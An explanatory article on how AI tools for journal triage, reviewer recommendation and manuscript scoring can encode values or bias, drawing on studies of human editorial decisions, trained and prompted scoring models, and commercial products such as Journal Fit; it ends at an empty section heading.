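# Values and bias in AI tools for journal triage, reviewer selection and manuscript scoring

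## What the tools do and what counts as bias in them

When a scholarly journal receives a manuscript, an editor first decides whether to reject it, redirect it to another journal or send it to outside experts for review. This is called editorial triage, and a rejection at this stage is a desk rejection. Software is now used in almost every step of the process. Some programs check for missing paperwork or signs of fraud. Scoring tools give a manuscript a number or grade for quality, fit or likely acceptance, reviewer recommenders suggest people to review it, and newer products draft a review. Many recent tools use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read a manuscript and write or score a review.

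Springer Nature, one of the biggest journal publishers, reported in its press release *Springer Nature embraces AI tools across the publishing process* (2026) that nearly 60 AI tools were in use in 2025 and that over 1.5 million papers had "benefited" from them. A journal that lets such tools influence which papers get reviewed has reason to ask whether they treat some authors, topics or ways of writing worse than others. It also needs to know whether they do so more than its own editors and reviewers do, since people have preferences too.

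### A submission on its way through a journal

When an author submits a manuscript to a Springer Nature journal, the publisher's submission platform, Snapp, collects competing interests, author contributions and a data availability statement in separate fields. It then checks that the manuscript is complete and includes ethics and consent declarations if the work needs them. A plagiarism checker compares the text with published work, and the editor receives a recommendation on whether to proceed, according to the publisher's page *Research integrity*.

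In January 2025 Springer Nature added a tool that checks 14 aspects of a submission's suitability before review, including data availability, human and animal ethics, clinical trials and the threat of misuse. It alerts the editor when a manuscript may be unsuitable, and the editor can hold the manuscript back from reviewers. In the launch announcement, *Authors, editors and peer reviewers supported with launch of new AI tool* (2025), the publisher promised that a human expert would double-check the results each time before a final decision. Hudson Reuss (2025), in *Harnessing AI to power research integrity*, advertised the same tool as a way for editors to stop unsound submissions "without much time or effort". These promises are in tension, since a careful second look takes time. The publisher already had SnappShot, which examines images, and Geppetto, which looks for text from paper mills,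 businesses that sell fabricated papers.

Checks of this sort mostly don't assess the merit of the research, but scope and quality tools come closer to doing so. Elsevier, another large publisher, offers its editors Evaluate Manuscript, which Stoop (2024) described in *Announcing the new "Evaluate Manuscript"*. It gives the editor an indication of how well the paper fits the journal's scope, the five most similar papers in the journal and in Scopus (Elsevier's database of publications), a three-year trend for the topic, and other journals that might take the paper. The same display shows the authors' names and institutions alongside the scope rating. Springer Nature's Editor Evaluation tool goes beyond scope, and the publisher describes it as a quick way to know whether a paper rests on sound science. The publisher ran it on nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025. Other products combine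 several qualities into one number, such as the 0–10 score described in ALPSP's *Alchemist Review launches Journal Fit* (2025).

If the paper passes triage, the editor needs reviewers. Stoop writes in *Supporting you in finding the best reviewer candidates* that Elsevier's Find Reviewers tool uses AI to recommend candidates from Scopus data and also lists people who have volunteered to review for the journal. The editor chooses whom to invite.

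The journal's policy then determines what the invited reviewers see. In single-anonymous review (often called single-blind), the reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors do not know who the reviewers are. In double-anonymous review, neither side knows who the other is. The editor normally sees the authors' names under both systems, so double-anonymous review does not address bias in desk decisions unless the journal also hides the names from the editor. Reviewers may also already know who wrote a paper if it circulated online before submission, as most economics papers now do.

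Software can also write part of the review. Enago, a publishing-services company, sells journals an LLM product called PeerAI, which includes Editor Consult for triage, a Reviewer Assistant, and a Peer Review Report. Enago says that PeerAI gives evidence and reasoning for its recommendations and leaves the final judgement to people. Larger projects are planned, including the one reported in Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026).

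### Rules, trained models and prompted models

Developers build these tools in three main ways, and the method determines where a judgement about good research can get in.

The simplest tools apply a fixed rule. Someone writes down a condition, such as including a data availability statement, and the software checks every manuscript against it. Springer Nature's detector of odd phrasing works in nearly this way. It searches for phrases such as "counterfeit consciousness" in place of "artificial intelligence", which suggest that an author ran copied text through a paraphrasing program. If the tool finds a number of them, the publisher withdraws the submission, according to Information Today Europe's *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools*. Even editors who dislike a fixed rule can read it and tell exactly which manuscripts it will catch.

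A model trained on past decisions has no such written condition. The developer collects old manuscripts with their outcomes, and an algorithm finds the features of the text that best predict acceptance. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) summarises one such model, which Checco and colleagues built in 2021 from the peer review data of three academic conferences. Their neural network predicted reviewers' decisions with significant accuracy from fairly superficial features: word distributions, readability measures and document formatting. This is a little alarming, because formatting is a poor reason to accept a paper. Formatting may predict acceptance because careful researchers also format carefully. It may also do so because first impressions sway reviewers, in which case the model has learned to reproduce that bias. Checco and colleagues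 warned that such a system could reinforce reviewers' existing biases about language and region.

A journal that uses a prompted LLM does not need to train anything. Someone writes an instruction that names the criteria and the scale, attaches the manuscript, and the model returns a score or a report. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used four LLMs this way to produce over 29,000 evaluations of 1,220 economics papers, with ratings for overall quality and for dimensions such as originality and rigour. Those models are old by now, but the set-up is common, and Enago similarly lets the publisher choose the review criteria, the editorial priorities and the LLM. The journal can read its own prompt, but it cannot inspect what the model already associates with words like "rigorous". Those associations come from a huge body of human writing that nobody at the journal selected and that, as Pataranutaporn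 and colleagues point out, includes many published papers with their authors' names and affiliations.

Finding out which method a product uses can be harder than it should be. In *Harnessing technology to boost inclusion in peer review*, Elsevier says that Find Reviewers uses AI and machine learning models to match a paper with researchers. Elsevier's editors open the tool in Editorial Manager, a submission system made by Aries Systems. In *Transform Reviewer Search and Screening in EM with Find Reviewers using Scopus*, Aries says that the results depend only on parameters the editor chooses and not on machine learning, "which can be subject to bias". The two companies may be describing different versions or search options, but an editor who wants to audit the tool would have to ask which method it uses.

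### Bias, error, legitimate difference and disputed values

People often call a result biased because they dislike it, so testing for bias requires a narrower definition. A journal judges manuscripts by criteria such as soundness, importance and fit. An editor, reviewer or tool is biased if, when two manuscripts meet those criteria equally well, it rates one lower because of something the criteria do not mention, such as the author's university.

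Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define bias more strictly, as a direct causal effect of one variable on another that people consider unjustified. An author's institution has a causal effect on a manuscript's score if the score would have been different had the institution been different. That effect is a bias if it is direct and people consider it unjustified. The definition suggests testing a tool by changing the institution's name, leaving the manuscript unchanged, and checking whether the score changes.

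They define a disparity more broadly, as a direct or indirect causal effect with a bias somewhere along the path. Suppose a funder unfairly passes over researchers at small universities. Those researchers then run smaller studies, which a scoring tool marks down. If study size is a fair criterion, the tool is not biased against small universities, and swapping the affiliation on a manuscript would not change its score. The scores would still reflect the funder's bias. A journal might want to address this, but adjusting the tool would not remove the cause.

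Error is not the same as bias. A tool that often misreads methods sections and gives sound papers low scores is a bad tool, but it is biased only if its mistakes fall disproportionately on one group of authors or papers, for example if it misreads qualitative methods far more often than statistical ones. Telling the two apart is difficult because, as Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026) note in *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, nobody has an objective measure of a manuscript's quality that is independent of expert evaluation.

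Unequal outcomes do not prove bias. Laband and Piette found in 1994 that economics journals were more likely to accept papers by authors with ties to the editor, but also that these papers went on to collect more citations. The editors may have been favouring people they knew, using their contacts to find good work, or both, and no one could tell which from acceptance rates alone.

Value encoding means building a judgement about what research should be into a tool's target, criteria, weights, data or cut-off. A tool that rewards novelty will rank a careful replication below a surprising first result, even if it applies that standard equally to every author. An editor who thinks journals publish too few replications will object, and testing for unequal treatment will not answer the objection, because the tool treats all authors the same.

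The line between bias and value encoding is not entirely firm. Traag and Waltman treat whether an effect is justified as an ethical question that data cannot settle. They discuss *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an American employment case in which a company required a high-school diploma. The requirement excluded applicants of some races more than others, and the judge ruled that the company's business did not need it. Traag and Waltman call this a diploma bias that produced a racial disparity, but one could equally say that the company applied a bad criterion evenly. Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013) point out in *Bias in peer review* that any notion of bias presupposes an ideal, usually an unstated one. The distinction is still useful to someone overseeing a tool because the remedies differ. Testing can reveal whether a tool applies a criterion unequally, but editors have to debate whether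 the criterion itself is right, preferably before they buy the software.

### How human editors and reviewers compare

The best recent data on human triage come from Zhang and colleagues' analysis of 110,303 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and its sister journal *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. *Science* accepted 6.1% overall, and the rate varied widely with the paper's authors and subject.

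| Characteristic | Higher acceptance rate at *Science* | Lower acceptance rate at *Science* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prestige of corresponding author's institution | 11.6% (top fifth) | 3.4% (bottom two fifths) |
| Corresponding author's country | 8.3% (US or Canada) | 2.5% (China) |
| Topic | 9.6% (viruses, infection, RNA, immune response) | 1.7% (politics, economics, gender, social side of COVID) |
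| Number of authors | 9.9% (10 or more) | 3.3% (1 to 5) |
| Corresponding author's gender | 6.4% (men) | 5.3% (women) |

None of these gaps measures bias. Rich universities can pay for better equipment and larger studies, so their papers may well be stronger on average. China has in the past paid researchers for publishing in famous journals, which could have encouraged submissions with little chance of acceptance. Clauset, one of the study's authors and a deputy editor at *Science Advances*, told the University of Vermont that none of the findings establish causality.

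Among corresponding authors based in the United States, those with Chinese surnames did worse than those with other surnames at nearly every step at both journals. Chinese bounties should matter much less for these authors, so the bounty explanation looks incomplete. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups' papers could still differ in quality or topic.

*Science* rejected most submissions at the desk, sending only 17.4% to peer review, and accepted 35.3% of those reviewed. After the researchers controlled for topic, team size and other characteristics, the advantage of the most prestigious institutions was about a third as large in the final decision as in the choice of papers for review. Perhaps outside experts pay more attention to the work and less to the authors' institutions. Selection could produce the same pattern, since papers from little-known institutions that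 get past a sceptical editor may be unusually good. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if *Science* hid the authors' identities on about a third of a year's submissions, the experiment could detect effects of prestige, country or team size on the journal's advisory board, even if those effects were half as large as estimated.

Human editors also prefer some kinds of research to others, regardless of who wrote it. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found that papers high in novelty or conventionality tended to do better, and that both qualities were more closely associated with editors' desk decisions than with reviewers' recommendations. Many editors would say that exercising such preferences is part of their job. A model trained on their decisions would learn these preferences too.

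The evidence on gender bias in peer review is less alarming than the public debate. Squazzoni, Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Peer review and gender bias*, studied 145 journals and found that peer review and editorial decisions did not penalise manuscripts by women. Their preprint, *No evidence of any systematic bias against manuscripts by women*, covers almost 350,000 submissions and uses a statistical model to compare acceptance if all the authors were women with acceptance if all were men. The model estimated that manuscripts by women were 5% more likely to be accepted in biomedical and health journals and 1.5% more likely in life and physical sciences, with almost no difference in the social sciences.

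These findings call for caution for two reasons. First, the researchers had no independent measure of quality and used referees' recommendations instead, so unfair recommendations would distort the comparison. When they examined the recommendations separately, they found only small gender effects, whose direction varied by field. Second, the data on desk rejections, which matter most for triage, covered only 61 journals from one publisher. Editors at those journals desk-rejected manuscripts with more women among the authors more often in the physical sciences, and perhaps in the life sciences, but less often in the other fields.

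*Gender differences in peer review outcomes and manuscript impact at six journals* (Fox and Paine, 2019) examined more than 23,000 manuscripts at ecology and evolution journals and found that editors sent papers with female and male first authors to review equally often. Papers with female first authors then got slightly worse review scores and more rejections, though this varied by journal. The pattern is clearer in the choice of reviewers. *Gender bias in scholarly peer review* (Helmer, Schottdorf and colleagues, 2017) found that women were under-represented among the reviewers of the Frontiers journals and that editors of both genders tended to pick reviewers of their own gender.

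All of these are records of what journals did with different papers. Testing whether a name changes the verdict on the same paper takes an experiment, and Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) ran a large one in *Nobel and novice*. Two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. Smith, who holds a Nobel prize in economics, had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, so affiliation could not explain any difference. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and varied whose name they saw.

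In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. The manuscript then listed Smith, Inoua or nobody as corresponding author. Reviewers recommended rejection in 22.6% of the 102 reports with Smith's name, 48.2% of the 110 with no name, and 65.4% of the 101 with Inoua's name. Every pairwise difference was statistically significant.

Smith's name also raised the reviewers' ratings of whether the figures and tables were appropriate and whether the data supported the conclusions. Reviewers could judge both from the paper itself, so this is a fairly clear case of unequal application of criteria. A laureate's name is arguably real evidence about claims that a reader cannot check, so its influence there is easier to defend.

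The size of the effect may not generalize, because the experiment used one paper in one field and few authors are as famous as Smith. The reviewers also knew that their reports would be part of a study, though not what it was testing, and they were giving recommendations, which an editor can ignore. Another result makes the case for hiding names less clear. When the invitation named Inoua, the reviewers who agreed to review were milder, and his disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. In this experiment, then, anonymity would mostly have removed the famous author's advantage, with a less certain gain for the unknown one.

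These human figures are comparable only with tool figures of the same type. If a scoring tool passes more papers from famous universities, its results should be compared with the gaps at *Science*, which reflect both quality and bias in unknown proportions. If the tool's score changes when only the name on a manuscript changes, the finance experiment is a better comparison, though it was a harsh test of the humans.

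## Deciding what a manuscript score should measure

Nobody can measure a manuscript's quality directly, so every scoring tool uses a proxy target, something measurable that stands in for quality. A developer can train a model to predict whether reviewers will accept a paper, how many citations it will attract, what rank of journal will publish it, or what grade a panel of experts would give it. If a journal prompts an LLM instead, the criteria it writes in the prompt are the target. Each target favours some kinds of research over others. Hiding authors' names does not correct this bias, because it results from the choice of target, which doesn't depend on data about authors.

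Even a single publisher may need scores that measure different things. PLOS, a non-profit open-access publisher, instructs the editors of *PLOS One* and four sister journals to judge papers on validity and rigour, "not on the perceived importance or novelty of findings". Nine other PLOS journals also require a paper to interest the research community. A score that includes such interest would suit *PLOS Genetics* but break the rules of *PLOS One*.

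### Past acceptance

A journal's own past decisions are the easiest training data for it to get. A model trained on them reproduces the reviewers' mistakes along with their good judgement, and it has little basis for scoring the kinds of manuscript those reviewers rarely saw.

Checco, Bracciale and colleagues built the neural network described earlier (*AI-assisted peer review*, 2021). They collected about 3,300 papers submitted to a wireless communications conference in 2018 and to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2018 and 2019. They recorded which common words each paper used, along with 25 overall measures such as sentence length, page count, file size, the ratio of text to images and standard readability scores. They trained the network on some of the papers and tested it on the rest.

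At the wireless conference, which accepted about half of its submissions, the network predicted the decision correctly 74% of the time. The researchers found nothing in the ICLR documents that predicted acceptance, so they tried to predict the average review score instead. On a ten-point scale, the network's predictions were off by 0.79 points on average, a small improvement over the 0.96 from guessing the same middling score for every paper.

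To find out what the network had learned, Checco and colleagues slightly altered individual documents and observed how the predictions changed. Some of the rules made little sense. One paper lost points because it did not contain the word "decoding", probably because the conference had received a lot of papers about decoding. An early version of the network gave papers higher scores if they contained certain first names, although the researchers had removed author names from the data. The names may have remained in the reference lists. Developers can catch some of these rules by inspecting a model this way, but they can't read through every parameter, since the larger version of the network had over half a million.

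The best use of such a network depends on why superficial features predict acceptance. If they reflect careful research, a journal could reasonably use the score for desk rejection. If they merely sway reviewers' first impressions, Checco and colleagues suggest giving the tool to authors, who could fix typos and layout before a reviewer sees them. This would particularly help authors whose first language is not English. The data fit both explanations. A journal that cannot tell which is correct should probably not use the score for desk rejection.

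Past decisions also reflect the research fashions of their time. In *Textual analysis of artificial intelligence manuscripts reveals features associated with peer review*, Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière examined 12,364 AI manuscripts, mostly preprints from 2007 to 2017. Using only the words in the title, abstract or introduction, their model predicted acceptance somewhat better than chance, scoring between 0.58 and 0.68 on a measure where random guessing gets 0.5. Word stems from machine learning, such as "neural", "gradient" and "train", predicted acceptance, while stems from the older symbolic approach to AI, such as "logic", "rule" and "knowledg", predicted rejection.

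A scoring tool trained on these outcomes would mark down a paper on symbolic logic for its subject. The lower score might fairly reflect quality, if the best researchers had moved to neural networks. Reviewers might also have been following a trend, or giving a lot of weight to benchmark results, on which neural networks did well. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière worry that a field which penalises unfashionable methods could miss its next breakthrough, and note that deep learning itself came from such a breakthrough.

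Their data have a more basic problem, which they acknowledge in part. For most manuscripts, nobody knew the real decision. The dataset's creators matched preprints to the published proceedings of major conferences and labelled the unmatched ones "probably rejected". A logic paper with that label may have gone to a specialist venue and never been submitted to those conferences. The finding is therefore good evidence of what a model would learn from such data, but weaker evidence of what reviewers did.

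The two studies' findings on readability also conflict. Checco and colleagues report that papers with high readability scores were more likely to get a favourable recommendation. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière found that accepted papers were less readable on two standard formulas and used more jargon, both inside and outside the United States. The samples and measures differ, and the effects in the larger study were small. Still, a journal could end up rewarding plain prose or jargon depending on which sample its tool was trained on, without having decided to reward either.

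### Citations and journal rank

Citations look more objective than reviewers' decisions because they come from many readers over several years. But a new manuscript has none, so a triage tool must forecast them from features that tend to go with high citation counts, some of which have little to do with merit. Papers with more authors, institutions and countries tend to attract more citations, and so do papers on popular topics. A tool that forecasts citations well will therefore favour large international teams working on popular topics.

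In *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023) note that relying on such indicators can disadvantage groups that work on applications rather than on theory or methods. An engineer who adapts a known technique for use in small hospitals may help many patients but receive few citations. The same researchers found quality grades harder to predict than citations had been in earlier work, and they suggest that highly cited specialties are not always high-quality ones.

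A developer could instead use the rank of the journal that eventually published each paper. This target is convenient because it is available as soon as a paper appears. However, it favours manuscripts that read like articles in prestigious journals and counts against good work published in small or regional ones. Thelwall and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Thelwall that used the citation rate of a paper's journal as a stand-in for the paper's quality. The model beat chance in all 326 fields, but it seemed to do so partly by picking up house style and boilerplate text, which identify a journal well but are almost no help in judging whether a particular study is sound.

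### Expert grades

Grades from experts who have read the paper come closer to what most editors mean by quality. They are expensive to collect, so the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a useful source. In this periodic national assessment, panels of senior researchers grade universities' published work for originality, significance and rigour. The top grade, 4\*, means world-leading, and the grades help determine how much public funding each university receives.

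For a trial linked to the 2021 assessment, Thelwall and colleagues obtained the provisional grades of 84,966 journal articles. They merged the lowest grades, which earn no funding, leaving three levels to predict. They tried 32 machine-learning methods with up to 1,000 inputs per article. These included the article's citations, the number of authors, the first author's publication and citation record, the journal's citation rate, and 990 text features, mainly words and phrases from titles and abstracts. They trained the models on half of the articles in each subject and used them to predict the grades of the rest.

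In the best subjects, the predictions were right 72% of the time. The baseline, giving every article the most common grade, works out at about 52% accuracy, and 72% is 42% of the way from there to perfect accuracy. The preprint, by Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) under the same title, lists the correlation between predicted and actual grades in each subject, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

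| REF subject | Correlation of predicted with actual grades |
| --- | --- |
| Clinical medicine | 0.56 |
| Economics and econometrics | 0.51 |
| Physics | 0.47 |
| Engineering | 0.27 |
| Sociology | 0.18 |
| Philosophy | 0.07 |
| Art and design | 0.03 |

Small samples explain only some of the weak results. Philosophy had just 426 articles, but engineering had 12,511, the most of any subject, and its correlation was still low. The researchers think judging a paper's contribution often takes background knowledge that these inputs lack, and that some fields depend on it more than others. A publisher that validated a tool on medical papers and then used it across its whole list would be making a serious mistake.

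The trial's predictions were more accurate for whole universities than for individual articles. In clinical medicine, universities' average predicted grades correlated at 0.90 with their actual averages, because errors on individual articles partly cancelled out. This averaging doesn't help an author whose paper a journal rejects. The remaining errors tended to disadvantage universities with high average grades, because the only possible error on an article that deserves the top grade is to grade it too low.

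The REF did not adopt the system. Its panel members found the accuracy insufficient, even for the subsets of articles with the highest-confidence predictions. It is hard to judge how demanding their standard was, because nobody knows how often two REF panels would give the same article the same grade. The best available estimate comes from one panel that apparently graded several articles twice by accident and gave the same grade about 85% of the time.

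The researchers also considered a more limited use, in which panel members would see the predictions only for articles they found hard to grade. They thought this would help technically but recommended against it because the models relied on journal citation rates, and British research bodies had spent years trying to stop people from judging papers by where they appear. Academics might also have responded by chasing high-impact journals or forming groups to cite one another. The decision seems right to metrics reformers but frustrating to busy panel members, and a journal would face the same choice with any score that authors can learn to game.

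The trial was a more favourable case than journal triage, because its articles already had citations and a publication venue, which a manuscript at triage lacks. An LLM that reads the full text can use information that these models lacked, and would need its own test. Using expert grades as the target would still be open to question, because they reflect what the panel values. The preprint points out that a model might learn which topics and methods the strongest research groups use and award grades on that basis, and it calls such predictions "accurate but undesirable".

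### Written criteria and prompted models

A journal that prompts an LLM to score manuscripts can avoid using past decisions or citations as targets. The journal's values are then easier to see and debate, but the scores depend heavily on a few sentences of instructions and on how the model interprets them.

The REF's guidance for assessors is an obvious text to borrow, and it describes the grades and the criteria of originality, significance and rigour in about a page and a half. In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025) gave a lightly adapted version to an LLM as a system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every request. They regard the guidance as reasonably neutral between schools of thought, because the REF commits to assessing all types of research fairly and anyone can read the text and object. Part of this neutrality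 comes from vagueness. One assessor can take "rigour" to mean reproducible results free of subjective judgement, while another looks for a researcher's reflection on their own role and a rich account of context.

The researchers then tested prompts that were not neutral. They chose sociology because its schools of thought, or paradigms, disagree about what counts as knowledge. Positivists, for example, hold that science can objectively measure social facts, while interpretivists hold that no neutral standpoint exists and that meaning emerges through everyday interaction. In a first study, the model, a version of GPT-4o mini, scored the titles and abstracts of 1,490 articles from eight pairs of opposing paradigms. It scored each article under five prompts. One was neutral. In the other four, the researchers told the model that it followed either the article's own paradigm or the rival one,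 with or without adding that it opposed the other side. The model gave most articles 3\*, so the researchers ran every prompt five times and averaged the scores to bring out finer differences.

Favouring a paradigm barely raised its articles' scores above the neutral level, but opposing it lowered them by much more. For 14 of the 16 paradigms, articles got their lowest average score under the prompt to follow the rival paradigm and oppose their own. Under the neutral prompt, articles from rival paradigms mostly got similar scores.

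This first study was fairly rough, because ChatGPT chose the pairs and wrote the database searches, and a manual check found that only 66% of the articles belonged to the paradigm they were meant to represent. The second study used five pairs that the researchers had checked against the literature, with 3,940 articles and 87% correctly matched. Its prompts were also subtler. They never named a paradigm, and they replaced open opposition with the phrase "You attach less value to the belief that". For seven of the ten paradigms, articles still got their lowest average score from the prompt that favoured the rival paradigm and devalued their own. The largest effect was on interpretivist work scored from a positivist position. Marxist sociology and materialist feminism were exceptions, since prompts that favoured their more cultural rivals did not lower their scores.

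The model also wrote a short report with each score, and Thelwall and colleagues could not find one that gave the paradigm as the reason for a low mark. One report on a low-scoring article included a request for "deeper theoretical engagement", which could appear in almost any review. An editor who read the report to check the score would have seen nothing wrong. This matters to journals because vendors often offer the written explanation as the safeguard against a bad score.

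The study is limited to one field and one model that is now old. It shows that a prompt can create a preference, not that the model has one when the prompt is neutral. LLMs may also favour some subjects without any prompting, but detecting that would take a different test. A journal is unlikely to tell its software that it believes in positivism, but an editor might well write "give priority to strong causal evidence" or "reward robust empirical results", which in sociology could amount to a milder version of the same instruction. The study did not test wording that mild, but a journal could easily do so by scoring the same papers with and without the sentence.

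Even when a prompt lists the criteria evenly, a model may not stress them as human reviewers do. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 LLMs review 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences, sorted the weaknesses the models raised into six categories, and compared each category's share with its share in human reviews of the same papers. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than the human reviewers did. The gap was 20.4 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, 15.0 for GPT-5.4 and 14.0 for Gemini-3-Flash. Several models devoted a larger share to reproducibility, by 13.1 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 11.2 for Llama-3.3-70B.

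Human reviewers are not necessarily right to complain so much about clarity. A model that reads dense prose easily might be fairer to an author who writes awkwardly. The models may also have commented on reproducibility as often as they did partly because the prompt listed it as a heading. The comparison measured the share of comments on each topic, not the topic's influence on the score. It still shows that switching from people to a model, or from one model to another, can change which faults get attention while the journal's official criteria stay the same. Li and colleagues found that Claude-Haiku-4.5, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 were closer to the human pattern than the rest. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so a journal would need to repeat the comparison with the model it uses.

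### Turning several criteria into one number

A journal that has chosen to score rigour, originality and significance still has to combine the three scores, even if the tool scores each one fairly. Suppose paper A is very rigorous but otherwise average, scoring 9, 5 and 5, while paper B scores a more even 6, 8 and 6.

| Rule | Paper A | Paper B | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 6.33 | 6.67 | B |
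| Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.4 | A |
| Rigour only | 9 | 6 | A |
| Lowest of the three scores | 5 | 6 | B |

The rows use the same scores and differ only in the rule. If originality and significance share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B once rigour counts for more than 40%. An editor would probably struggle to justify giving rigour 35% rather than 45%, yet that choice decides which paper ranks higher.

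Equal weights are a choice too, and they may not give the criteria equal influence. Suppose a tool averages four criteria and gives nearly every paper a 7 or 8 for rigour, while its novelty scores range from 2 to 9. Novelty can then move the average by up to 1.75 points and rigour by only 0.25, so the tool would rank papers mostly by novelty. A journal can check for this by comparing the spread of scores on each criterion across a few hundred past submissions.

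Human reviewers have the same problem, and each weighs the criteria in their own way. Reviewers who agree about a paper's strengths and weaknesses can therefore reach different verdicts, which researchers call commensuration bias. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) describes one attempt to fix this. In 2013 the organisers of AAAI, a major AI conference, wanted exciting but imperfect papers to beat safe but solid ones. Reviewers scored eight criteria from 1 to 6, and the organisers told them how to convert those scores into a recommendation. A paper deserved a strong accept if it had a 5 or 6 on some criterion and no 1 on any. Under that rule, a clearly written paper that was below average in every other way would have earned a strong accept. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

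Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the conversion from the reviewers themselves. Each review contains a list of criterion scores, *x*, and an overall recommendation, *y*. The method looks for a single function *f* that turns criterion scores into recommendations for everybody. There is one restriction: if one paper scores at least as high as another on every criterion, its recommendation must be at least as high. The function does not have to be a set of weights. It could treat a very low score for rigour as fatal, for example, whatever the other scores are. Among all the functions that satisfy the restriction, the method picks the one that makes this total as small as possible across all reviews:

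Σ |*y* − *f*(*x*)|

The method finds the common standard that departs least from what reviewers recommended. It then applies that standard to every review, so a novel paper is no longer rejected because one of its reviewers cares unusually little about novelty.

The researchers could have measured the departures differently, for instance by squaring them so that large disagreements count for more. Peer review has no true scores to test against, so they chose a measure by asking what properties a fair method should have. If all the reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the method should agree with them. If two papers' recommendations are each sorted from highest to lowest, and the first paper's are at least as high as the second's at every position, the first paper should not end up below the second. And no reviewer should be able to pull the result towards their own view by reporting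 false recommendations. The researchers proved that, within the family of formulas they considered, only the sum of absolute differences has all three properties.

The proof holds for an idealised case in which every reviewer reads every paper and they all give a paper the same criterion scores. The method then gives each paper the median of its recommendations. Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) observe in *No Agreement Without Loss* that the criterion scores then have no influence on the result. They also point out that a median can miss clear differences between papers. If four reviewers give one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another 8, 8, 9 and 8, both papers get 8. Squaring the differences would separate the papers, but reviewers could then gain by exaggerating. Barceló and colleagues prove more generally that any method that changes smoothly with the data, respects unanimous recommendations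 and always registers a clear advantage like the second paper's can be manipulated.

In practice, reviewers also disagree about the criterion scores. When Barceló and colleagues allowed for this, they found that a small misreport could change the outcome greatly. Manipulation is probably a smaller worry for a journal that learns weights from a dozen of its own editors than for a conference with thousands of competing reviewers. The instability would still matter to the journal, because an honest mistake could have the same effect.

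Noothigattu and colleagues applied their method to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. The conference had accepted 79.2% of the papers the method selected. The researchers call the method's selection arguably an improvement, but they had no independent evidence about which list was better.

The method also does not resolve the main question of values. It learns the standard that reviewers already share, so if a field undervalues replications, the learned function will too. Because it pools all reviews, the largest subfields can set the standard for the rest. It takes the criterion scores as given, including any bias in them. In the finance experiment by Huber and colleagues, a Nobel laureate's name raised reviewers' ratings of whether the data supported the conclusions. Even a perfectly fair conversion would carry that advantage into the final score.

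In a more modest use of the approach, the organisers of AAAI 2022 identified reviews whose recommendation was far out of line with their criterion scores, so that decision-makers could look at those cases themselves. A journal could do the same with a scoring tool, by learning from its editors' past judgements how criterion scores convert to an overall score and flagging manuscripts where the tool's overall score departs from that conversion.

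### A commercial example: Journal Fit

Alchemist Review, a product of the software company Hum, gives each submission a Journal Fit assessment. Silverchair offers it in ScholarOne Manuscripts, its widely used submission system, and promises that desk-reject and redirect decisions will "take minutes". According to Hum's *IOP Publishing Explores Expanded Use of Alchemist Review for Editorial Workflows*, the physics publisher IOP is extending Alchemist Review to most of its own journals.

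In its earlier form, Journal Fit was a number from 0 to 10, calculated from relevance to scope, novelty, scientific rigour, and significance and impact. Hum stated that the four criteria had equal weight. Scores of 7 or above appeared in green as a good fit, scores from 4 to 6.9 in yellow, and lower scores in red. Hum deserves credit for publishing the formula, because it lets an editor work out how each criterion affects the score.

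A careful replication study within a journal's scope might score 9 for scope, 9 for rigour, 2 for novelty and 4 for significance. Its average would be 6.0, and the tool would mark it yellow. Judged only on scope and rigour, as *PLOS One* would want, it would get 9. A paper on a fashionable subject that the journal does not cover might score 2 for scope, 9 for novelty, 8 for rigour and 9 for significance. Its average would be 7.0, and the tool would mark it green, as a good fit. An average lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another, which is a poor way to handle scope. Yet Hum offered the tool in its launch announcement as a remedy for editors' frustration at opening a manuscript and finding it completely off-scope.

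Hum has since replaced the number with the labels Strong Fit, Potential Fit and Weaker Fit, in a November update described in its *Feature Overview*. The tool now "synthesizes" the four criteria and their explanations instead of averaging scores, and old scores do not convert directly into the new labels. It also uses a Journal Profile of the journal's purpose, scope, accepted paper types and exclusions, and it can use the paper's type when the submission system supplies it.

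This could well be an improvement, because a synthesis can treat a paper outside the journal's scope as unsuitable however novel it is, and can hold a replication to the standards for replications. But the overview gives no weights, so an editor can no longer calculate how much low novelty counts against a paper. The explanations help somewhat, though in the sociology experiment the written reports did not show what had lowered the scores.

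A journal's values now enter the tool through the Journal Profile. Hum advises having an editor review the profile, including any considerations that should not automatically count against a suitable manuscript, before relying on an assessment. A journal that welcomes replications could say so there. Its editors could test whether the statement has any effect by running the same twenty replications through the tool with and without that sentence in the profile and comparing the labels.

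## Testing for bias by author name, institution and career stage

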